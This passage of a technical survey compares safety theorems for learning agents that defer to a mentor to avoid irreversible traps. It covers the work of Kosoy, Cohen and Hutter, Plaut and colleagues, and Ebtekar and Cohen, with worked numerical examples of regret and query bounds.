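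The comparison with the mentor also starts from wherever the agent is. Like asymptotic optimality, it does not count the loss from having already entered a trap, so protection against traps has to come from a separate theorem.

### Respecting precedent

That theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. Let w_E be the initial probability of a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. With probability at least

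1 − (1 − p)/w_E,

the agent never causes the event for the first time by an action of its own. The mentor may still cause it. The designer does not have to describe the event, but the agent's list must contain every world-model up to some level of computational complexity, and checking whether the event has happened must not be too complex for that list.

Until the event happens, the world-model that predicts ruin makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can distinguish them. If p is high enough, the agent always includes the ruinous model when it computes the worst case. Any plan that begins by causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses a different plan or defers to the mentor.

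The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is one in a million, it needs p = 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. The designer usually cannot calculate w_E for an event nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, which should make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over.

This also changes what the mentor has to know. Cohen and Hutter describe Kosoy's 2019 result as a regret bound for an agent with an expert mentor, although Kosoy's advisor only has to be an expert at avoiding traps. The mentor sets a minimum standard for the pessimistic agent's performance, but the agent's safety comes from its pessimism. The mentor therefore doesn't have to recognise a complicated disaster approaching, as long as they would never wander into one.

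Even an extremely pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose that heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor tosses a fair coin, for an average reward of 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever the value of p, the agent takes heads more than half the time in the long run. It has to match the mentor's value at every late step, even when it is about to take tails. If it alternated tails and heads, discounting would put its value just before each tails slightly below 3/4, so it has to take extra heads. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent approaches the best possible average of 1. Kosoy's 2019 agent does approach it, because a fair coin is a sane advisor here.

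### Underestimating every action

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop rewards. Their agent tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as the mentor, whom they call the demonstrator. It has a countable list of models of the mentor, one of which must be true, and it updates its beliefs only when the mentor acts. It needs no model of the environment.

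The imitator ranks its models by probability. It considers a model if that model's probability is at least a fraction κ (α in the paper) of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. At most 1/κ models can qualify. A model that falls out of this top set may return, whereas Kosoy's agent drops improbable hypotheses permanently.

The imitator takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any top model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with probability 0.3.

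If the first model is true, the mentor takes the second action in 30 per cent of the rounds in which the imitator asks. The overall probability of the second action is then 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.39, or 1.3 times what it would be if the mentor always acted. In general, if the true model is in the top set, the overall probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the mentor's, where θ is the probability of asking, so an action that the mentor would never take has probability zero.

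This also handles the advisor who takes the fatal one of two actions with probability one in a billion, for whom Kosoy's 2019 algorithm does no better than a coin toss. The imitator's minimum probability for each action is one in a billion, so it almost certainly asks, and the total risk in that round is about two in a billion. With κ = 0.001, seeing the mentor act once removes the wrong model from the top set, and after that the risk in each round is the same as the mentor's.

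If the true model's initial probability is w, the probability that it ever falls out of the top set is at most κ/w. The reciprocal of its probability starts at 1/w and never rises on average when the true model generates the evidence, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/κ is at most κ/w. The same argument applies to Kosoy's agent, whose initial probabilities are all 1/N. It limits the risk of dropping the true hypothesis to ηN whichever hypothesis is true, whereas Kosoy's proof limits only the average risk.

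### From probabilities to a number of queries

Let θ_t be the probability that the imitator asks in round t. The main bound is

expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ B, where B = |A| · (24/w + 12)/κ³,

and |A| is the number of actions. The cubes come from the fact that the imitator controls its own supply of evidence. If it saw the mentor act in every round, the squares of the disagreement between its top models would have a finite sum. But it sees the mentor only with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ.

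To get the number of queries, take the first n rounds and let m be the average expected probability of asking. The cube of an average is at most the average of the cubes, so m³ is at most B/n. The expected number of queries, nm, is therefore at most

n^(2/3) · |A|^(1/3) · (24/w + 12)^(1/3)/κ.

The number of queries may grow without limit, but the share of rounds with a query is at most (B/n)^(1/3) after n rounds. This bound is below 1 only when n exceeds B. With two actions, w = 0.1 and a 1 per cent risk of losing the true model, κ is 0.001 and B is about 500 billion. The bound then falls to 10 per cent after 5 × 10¹⁴ rounds and to 1 per cent after 5 × 10¹⁷.

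B depends on w more strongly than is apparent from the formula, because κ has to be well below w. If κ = δw for a fixed risk δ, then B is about 24|A|/(δ³w⁴) for small w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence effectively quartic and do not know whether it can be improved. Making the prior probability of the truth ten times smaller raises the bound on queries by a factor of about 21, and the number of rounds needed to reach a given share of queries by a factor of 10,000. Cohen and colleagues suggest the same remedy of letting the mentor act alone at first. This works well if many models make clearly wrong predictions early on, but poorly if each wrong model disagrees with the mentor in only one round and that round is different for each model.

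In practice, the imitator may ask far less often than the theorem's bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulate a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features for each recommendation. The simulation has 3¹², or about 530,000, mentor-models. With κ = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. About three rounds in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked in roughly 4 per cent of those. If all the models start equally probable, B is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing here.

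The imitator can, however, ask about n^(2/3) times in n rounds, so the exponent 2/3 is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the only two mentor-models are a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + d. The imitator asks with probability d, and it needs on the order of 1/d² observed tosses to tell the coins apart. With d = 0.01 and κ = 0.001, it needs tens of thousands of tosses, so after a million rounds it has asked about 10,000 times and is usually still undecided. For any large n, setting d = n^(−1/3) gives about n^(2/3) queries in the first n rounds. Kosoy's 2019 agent would never delegate in this case, because both actions pass its check.

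### How the guarantees compare

| | Kosoy (2019) | Cohen and Hutter | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | finite MDP on a finite list | any on a countable list | any |
| Advisor or mentor | on the same list, never enters a trap, takes a best action with probability above ε | any on a countable list | any on a countable list |
| Standard | best policy from the start | mentor's policy from the current position | mentor's behaviour from the start |
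| Rate | total regret of order H^(3/4) | none | divergence from the mentor of order n^(2/3) |
| Delegations | limited in total for a fixed η | probability goes to 0, no rate | of order n^(2/3) in n rounds |
| Main cost of a long list | powers of N | p must be closer to 1 | powers of 1/w |

The prior weight w is more flexible than N, because a designer can give simple models a high probability and still include infinitely many complex ones. A mentor-model with w = 0.1 has the same bound whether the list has ten models or infinitely many. If all N models have equal weight, w is 1/N, and the imitator's bound on queries grows roughly as N^(4/3) at a fixed risk of discarding the true model. In the same case, Kosoy's limit on delegations grows as N ln N and doesn't increase with the number of rounds.

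### What Kosoy and Cohen had to assume in advance

In 2021, Kosoy and Cohen compared their bounds in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the imitation result. Cohen cared most about the ratio between the agent's probability of doing something unsafe and the advisor's, and wanted a bound that programmers could use without knowing how likely the advisor was to make each mistake. Kosoy had worked out the details only for an advisor who never takes unsafe actions, but replied that it would be straightforward to allow one who takes them with a probability δ much smaller than ε.

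The best regret bound would then require the designer to know both δ and ε, just as the 2017 agent requires the designer to know β. Kosoy pointed out that the imitator also has a parameter, κ. Cohen answered that setting κ requires guessing only the prior probability of the truth, not the probability that the advisor falls into each of a possibly infinite number of traps. But setting κ ten times too low makes the bound on queries ten times as high, and setting it ten times too high does the same to the bound on the risk of losing the true model.

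For a designer who does not know ε, Kosoy suggested letting the assumed value shrink as the horizon H grows, but more slowly than 1/H. With an assumed value of H^(−1/2), an advisor whose true ε is 0.01 meets the assumption at every horizon above 10,000, and normalised regret still goes to 0. The designer then knows how fast regret eventually falls, but has no numerical bound at any particular horizon, because the designer does not know at which horizon the assumption becomes true.

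Kosoy proposed the same approach for β, with 1/β shrinking more slowly than H^(−2/3). This looks like a mistake, because the 2017 regret bound contains H^(2/3)/β, which goes to 0 only if 1/β shrinks faster than H^(−2/3). An assumed β of H^(3/4) would work for a softmax advisor, whose β is of order H.

Kosoy could not give the ratio that Cohen wanted, but gave two rough bounds for the 2017 setting. The advisor's probability of an unsafe action is at most about e^(−β) per round, and the agent's is at most about H^(2/3)/β over a whole horizon. When H and β are both one million, these bounds are e^(−1,000,000) and 1 per cent, so the agent's is far higher. By contrast, the imitator's risk in any round is at most twice the mentor's as long as the true model stays in the top set.

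Kosoy attributed the difference to the two agents' goals. An imitator only has to behave like the advisor, whereas Kosoy's agent has to perform nearly optimally, which the advisor may not do. If the advisor rarely takes the best action, the agent must learn to take it often while avoiding fatal actions that the advisor also takes rarely. It can tell the two apart by their frequency only if δ is much smaller than ε. The imitator doesn't need to tell them apart, because it takes both as rarely as the advisor does.

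## 2025 to 2026: learning in infinite state spaces with a mentor

Someone has to write a finite list of environments with finitely many states for Kosoy's 2019 agent, and a list that contains the true model of the mentor for the agents of Cohen and colleagues. An agent that steers by continuous measurements may also never be in exactly the same state twice, so it can't just remember what an advisor did in each state. Plaut and colleagues, whose "Heaven or Hell" problem came up at the start, prove bounds on regret and on requests for help when states may never repeat. They posted the first version in February 2025, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final one in 2026. Their agent has no model of the environment. It tries only to do as well as its mentor, and it assumes that the mentor's answer in one state is a good guide to what to do in similar states.

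### A mentor to match

Each state is a point in n-dimensional space. For example, if the agent controls a boiler and sees its temperature and pressure, n is 2. The run lasts T rounds, and the agent knows T in advance. (In Kosoy's algorithm, T was the length of an interval.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and add up without discounting. The environment is an MDP in which some actions may be irreversible.

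The mentor follows a fixed policy with one action for each state. In any round, the agent may ask for the mentor's action in the current state. Under Kosoy's protocol the advisor takes the action, but here the mentor only names it and the agent acts.

Regret is the expected total reward the mentor would collect acting alone, minus the agent's expected total reward from the same starting state. The mentor's run is separate from the agent's, so if the agent enters a trap in round 5, its regret includes the reward it misses in every later round. The mentor's policy need not be optimal. If the mentor earns 1/2 per round where 1 is possible, an agent that also earns 1/2 has no regret. Following the mentor into a trap also adds no regret.

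An agent that asked the mentor in every round would have no regret, so the aim is to make both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. With finitely many states, the agent can do this by asking the first time it visits each state and repeating the answer on later visits. It then behaves exactly like the mentor and asks at most once per state. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from states that the agent has never seen.

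### Advice that carries over to similar states

Plaut and colleagues call their main assumption local generalisation. Suppose the agent is in state s and takes the action the mentor would take in another state, s′. Compared with the mentor's own choice for s, this changes the probability that the next state falls in any given set by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant. The agent's action therefore does nearly as well in s as the mentor's choice if s′ is close.

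The assumption compares two actions in the same state, so it allows the environment to behave very differently in neighbouring states. It restricts where the mentor switches actions. For example, the mentor could be a driver approaching a cliff, with the distance to the edge as the state. If the driver brakes 20 metres before the point where driving on would be fatal, an agent that follows the advice "drive on" for a few centimetres too long does little harm. If the driver brakes at the last possible moment, a few centimetres separate safety from certain death, and no value of L satisfies the condition. The mentor therefore has to leave a margin, and L is at least 1 divided by the width of that margin.

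### When the mentor's policy can be learned

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding one over the whole run. They prove that, in general, even with local generalisation, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help in a constant share of the rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

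Suppose states are drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal cells, and a coin toss for each cell decides the mentor's action there. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the distance to the nearest edge of the cell, which satisfies local generalisation with L = 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns the mentor's action in at most a tenth of the cells. It has to guess in the others, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 11. Longer runs allow more cells, so the same construction works against any agent whose share of queries shrinks as the run grows.

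The mentor's answer in one cell gives no information about the others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is learnable from examples. Two measures from learning theory make "learnable" precise, and both are easiest to state for two actions.

The VC dimension of a policy class is the size of the largest set of states where the class has a policy for every possible combination of actions. Threshold policies, for example, choose a below some point on a line and b above it. For any single state, some threshold policy chooses a and another chooses b, but none chooses b in the lower of two states and a in the higher, so this class has VC dimension 1. The class in the coin-toss example has VC dimension 10,000.

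The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner. The opponent picks each state after seeing the learner's previous answers, and may declare a prediction wrong whenever some policy in the class still fits everything the opponent has declared. A class of N policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N, so a thousand policies allow at most nine mistakes. For threshold policies the dimension is infinite. The opponent can always pick the midpoint of the range where the threshold may still lie, and each mistake halves that range without emptying it.

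The theorem needs one of two conditions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, and the environment may produce states in any way an MDP allows.
- The class has a finite VC dimension d, and the transitions are σ-smooth. This means that the probability of landing in any set of states is at most 1/σ times the probability that some fixed baseline distribution gives to that set.

Smoothness prevents the environment from picking an exact point, as the opponent does with the midpoints. With σ = 0.01, a set with a baseline probability of 0.1 per cent can receive a probability of at most 10 per cent. If a trap is a single state that the agent never leaves, smoothness also requires the baseline to give that state a probability of at least σ. With a uniform baseline, a trap has to be a region in which the agent keeps moving.

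These are the usual conditions under which a learner can predict a mentor's answers when mistakes are harmless. The proof turns such a learner into a safe agent through three reductions, each converting any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

### From constant supervision to occasional questions

The starting point is a learner that hears the mentor's answer after every round and tries to predict the next one. Under the conditions above, the expected number of wrong predictions in T rounds is of order

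d ln T + 1/σ,

without the 1/σ for the Littlestone condition.

The proof for the VC condition replaces the class with a finite list of at most (41T)^d policies. At least one of them disagrees with the mentor only on a set of states with baseline probability at most 1/T. Under smoothness, the chance of meeting one of these states is at most 1/(σT) per round, so this policy makes at most 1/σ mistakes on average over T rounds. A standard method, which gives policies less weight after they have been wrong, makes at most 1.58 times the sum of the best policy's mistakes and the natural logarithm of the list's length. With d = 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this bound is about 44 mistakes on average. The logarithm of a list's length also limits the number of delegations in Kosoy's proof, where it is the initial entropy.

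The first reduction lets the learner hear only some of the answers. The agent asks at random, with probability k/T in each round, and passes these answers to the learner as though the other rounds had not happened. Its prediction in a round never depends on whether it asks in that round, so the rounds with questions are a fair sample of all rounds. On average, they contain a share k/T of the mistakes. If the learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k rounds, the agent therefore makes at most

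(T/k) · R(k)

in T rounds. With k = 31,600 questions in a million rounds, the 44 mistakes become about 1,200. This would be a good result if mistakes were harmless, but a single one of them could be fatal.

### From few mistakes to harmless ones

The second reduction adds a check. The agent keeps a record of the states in which it asked the mentor, along with the mentor's answers. In each round, the learner predicts an action, and the agent looks for a recorded state within distance ρ of the current one in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and the answer to the record.

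The agent can therefore take a wrong action only if the mentor chose the same action at most ρ away. By local generalisation, the damage is then at most Lρ. If M is the expected number of wrong predictions, the total damage is at most

LρM,

whether a wrong action means a small loss or the end of the run. The check doesn't make the agent wrong less often. It only limits how much harm a wrong prediction can do.

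The agent asks the mentor for three reasons. It asks at random, k times on average, to teach the learner. It asks at most M times because the check has stopped a wrong prediction. It also asks when the prediction was right but no recorded state was close enough. Any two states that lead to this third kind of question and get the same answer are more than ρ apart, which limits how many fit into the region the agent visits. If this region has diameter D and there are |A| actions, the limit is of order |A| · (D/ρ)^n. Halving ρ multiplies it by about 2ⁿ, because in n dimensions a ball with half the radius has only 1/2ⁿ of the volume.

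In the two-environment example, where one action is fatal, the class contains two policies, "always a" and "always b". The agent has no record at the start, so it asks the mentor and takes the answer, a. From then on, it acts alone whenever the learner predicts a. If the learner predicts b, the agent asks again, because the record contains no state in which the mentor chose b, so it never enters the trap. Kosoy's agent asks only once, but this agent may ask in about half of the rounds until its first random question, because the learner receives only the answers to random questions.

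### From harmless mistakes to high reward

The third reduction turns a limit on damage into a limit on lost reward. Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. Action-based regret is what the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states the agent visits. State-based regret is what it loses by visiting different states than the mentor would have.

The second part is harder. The two runs start in the same state, and their state probabilities stay the same as long as the agent takes the mentor's actions. A wrong action that passes the check changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lρ, and these changes add up to at most R = LρM over the whole run. In every round, the probability that the agent is in any given set of states therefore differs by at most R from the probability that the mentor would be there. Since rewards are at most 1, the agent loses at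 most R in expected reward per round in this way, or TR in total.

The formal proof derives this from the second reduction's guarantee, which holds for every payoff function with local generalisation, even one the agent never observes. Plaut and colleagues set the payoff to the probability that the next state lies in a certain set, so the damage bound becomes a bound on how far the two runs can diverge.

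If rewards also satisfy local generalisation, the action-based regret is at most R and the total regret is at most (T + 1)R. Otherwise, the action-based regret is at most M, because each mistake loses at most one unit of reward, and the total regret is at most TR + M.

Because of the factor T, the bound counts the entire run as lost whenever a mistake makes the two runs diverge. The proof therefore works for irreversible environments without determining which mistakes can be undone. Kosoy's proof accounts for repairable mistakes separately, through the recoverable-error cost t̄. In an environment without traps, the bound of Plaut and colleagues is therefore much too pessimistic.

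### The rates

Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions and a distance of ρ = T^(−1/(n+1)). Regret is then at most of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

where E[Dⁿ] is the expected n-th power of the diameter of the states visited. Under the Littlestone condition, the terms with 1/σ disappear. The state space may be unbounded, but the bound on queries is useful only if the agent stays in a limited part of it. An agent that moves one unit further into unknown territory in every round has to keep asking.

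The exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The table ignores all other factors.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of T after a trillion rounds | Rounds until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.1% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 28% | 10²² |

These numbers are meaningless for an agent that sees camera images with thousands of pixels, unless a short description of each image captures what matters.

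The other factors in the bounds also matter. For one dimension, two actions, d = 1, σ = 0.1, L = 1 and states between 0 and 1, the explicit constants in the proofs bound regret by 5.4 per cent of T after a trillion rounds, with about a billion queries. After a million rounds, the regret bound exceeds T.

The first two reductions hold for any k and ρ, and choosing k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ρ = T^(−2/(2n+1)) gives better bounds. The numbers of random questions and of questions about unfamiliar states then grow at the same rate, and the bounds on regret and queries are both of order T^(2n/(2n+1)), apart from the logarithm. In one dimension, the exponent falls from 3/4 to 2/3. In the example with a trillion rounds, the bound on regret falls to about 0.5 per cent of T, and the bound on queries to about 300 million. The improvement is smaller in higher dimensions, where the old and new exponents are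 both close to 1.

For some classes, an agent can do far better than either rate. Suppose the mentor follows a threshold policy, the states are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the agent asks only when the new state lies between the highest state known to have answer a and the lowest known to have answer b. In round t, this happens with probability about 2/t, so the agent asks about 2 ln T times in T rounds, or about 28 times in a million, and never makes a mistake.

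This fails for a class that is only slightly richer. Suppose the mentor takes b inside one interval of unknown position and length, and a everywhere else. If the mentor always takes a, every new state might still lie in a short interval that the agent has missed, so an agent that asked whenever it was in doubt would never stop asking. Local generalisation lets it stop, because if the agent has seen the mentor take a on both sides of the new state, at a distance of at most ρ, then taking a does at most Lρ damage, whatever the mentor would do.

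### Beside the 2019 theorem

Kosoy's regret covers roughly one horizon H of rewards from the starting state, so a run of T rounds corresponds most closely to a horizon of H = T.

| | Kosoy's 2019 theorem | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regret measured against | best policy, from the start | mentor's policy, from the start |
| Environment | on a known finite list, finitely many states | unknown, infinitely many states, local generalisation |
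| Rewards | function known in advance | not used |
| Advisor | may act at random, never enters a trap, takes a best action with probability above ε | any fixed policy from a learnable class, with a margin before it changes actions |
| Total regret | T^(3/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Queries | T^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

In one dimension, the two regret exponents are equal, but the numbers of queries differ. After a trillion rounds, ignoring all other factors, Kosoy's agent has delegated 1,000 times and the agent of Plaut and colleagues has asked a billion times. Kosoy's agent needs to ask only until it has ruled out enough candidates on a finite list. The other agent has to keep sampling the mentor's answers throughout the run, because it never knows where an unusual answer might occur.

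The standard each agent is compared against matters more than the exponent in its regret bound. Kosoy's agent can surpass a clumsy advisor because it sees its rewards. The agent of Plaut and colleagues ignores rewards, so it cannot find out that the mentor could do better. Kosoy's 2017 agent also ignored rewards, but its advisor had to favour an optimal action, so copying the advisor's favourite action led to the best possible result.

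Each theorem covers some advisors that the other does not. A mechanic who never damages a machine but always runs it at half speed is not ε-sane, because he takes the best action with probability 0. Plaut and colleagues' theorem covers this mechanic, and the agent learns to run the machine at half speed. Kosoy's theorem allows an advisor who tosses a coin between two harmless actions, but Plaut and colleagues' theorem does not, because it requires the mentor to have one fixed answer for each state.

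The two theorems also differ in what the designer has to know. Kosoy's designer needs the probability of every transition under every hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues need only a class of policies that includes the mentor's, the length of the run, and a measure of the distance between states. The last requirement is harder to meet than it seems. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), the first version of the paper, compares it to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. If the detector rates a dangerous new state as similar to a safe old one, the guarantee no longer holds.

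### Was it the first such guarantee?

The first version's abstract also described the result as the "first no-regret guarantee" for general MDPs, including those with irreversible costs, which is a bolder claim than the final version makes. A no-regret guarantee means that regret grows more slowly than T.

If "general" only means that some actions may be irreversible, the claim was wrong. Kosoy's 2019 paper had already proved sublinear regret in finite MDPs with traps, against the stronger standard of the best policy. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* had also proved it for a large class of environments with several inescapable regions. Plaut and colleagues cited both papers and pointed out that Kosoy's agent relies on Bayesian inference, which is hard to compute for realistic lists of hypotheses. That is a good reason to want a different algorithm, but the earlier papers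 still proved sublinear regret first.

The claim was also too strong if "general" means every MDP, because the theorem requires local generalisation and one of the two learnability conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's negative result rules out a theorem without any such condition.

In the final abstract, Plaut and colleagues write that theirs "may be the first formal proof" that an agent can obtain high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an environment that is "unknown, unbounded, and high-stakes", without resets. The word "unbounded" matters because Kosoy's environments are finite. Cohen and Hutter's are not, but their performance result compares the agent with its mentor only from the agent's current position, so the narrower claim is consistent with both.

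The first version's proof used only the last of the three reductions, applied to the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell. Its regret was of order T^(2n/(2n+1)) and its queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In one dimension these are T^(2/3) and T^(5/6), compared with T^(3/4) for both in the final version, which thus allows fewer queries but more regret. The final version also adds d ln T and 1/σ, where the first version multiplied them. With d = 10 and σ = 0.01, this reduces the factor in the regret bound after a million rounds from about 14,000 to about 240.

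### Pessimism with a rate

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to the general environments of Cohen and Hutter and prove a rate of convergence. Their agent needs no notion of distance between states. It has a countable list of world-models that includes the true one, and it maximises expected discounted reward under its beliefs.

The agent is cautious because some of its models allow a very low reward, such as −99, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has seen high rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If it expects an average reward of 0.9 from carrying on, a new plan can raise this to 1 at best. If the agent gives the plan even a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a permanent −99, the plan is no better than carrying on.

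A mentor takes control in two situations. If the agent forecasts its value at −1 or lower, a mentor acts for one round. In addition, with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) rounds. With γ = 0.99, the random takeovers around round one trillion begin about once every 10,000 rounds and last about 460 rounds each. Random takeovers account for at most 7 per cent of all rounds up to that point.

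Ebtekar and Cohen describe their result as regret of order T^(2/3+δ) against the best mentor, for any δ > 0 (their ε). They bound the sum of the squared shortfalls, where the shortfall is the value of the best mentor's policy minus the value of the agent's, both from the agent's current position. So for any fixed amount, the agent falls short by at least that much in at most about T^(2/3) rounds. The plain sum of the shortfalls could still be of order T^(5/6), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The exponent does not depend on any dimension, because the agent learns a model from its list instead of covering a space with examples.

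A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious but weakens the bound, because the bound's main terms grow with the square of the penalty. With a penalty of −99, a single mentor, γ = 0.99 and an initial probability of 0.001 for the true model, the bound on the average squared shortfall takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds to fall below 1, the level below which it is informative.

As in Cohen and Hutter's paper, protection against traps comes from a separate theorem. If a short computer program can recognise an event, such as falling into a trap, the agent's own policy never brings it about before a mentor has done so. The new theorem is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's, whose safety bound also gets worse as the true environment becomes more complex.

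### Doing without the mentor

A mentor may be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits, for a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The problem is a bandit, so choices don't affect later inputs, and the paper models an irreparable error as a huge negative reward instead of a trap.

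If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm has sublinear expected regret, with a bound that depends on how often inputs are far from familiar ones. If every input is far from familiar ones, sublinear regret is impossible because the agent cannot safely discover when committing would be beneficial. The same obstacle arises in the two-environment problem with a safe third action. Without a mentor, the agent can learn more only if some unfamiliar inputs are close enough to familiar ones to be worth the risk.
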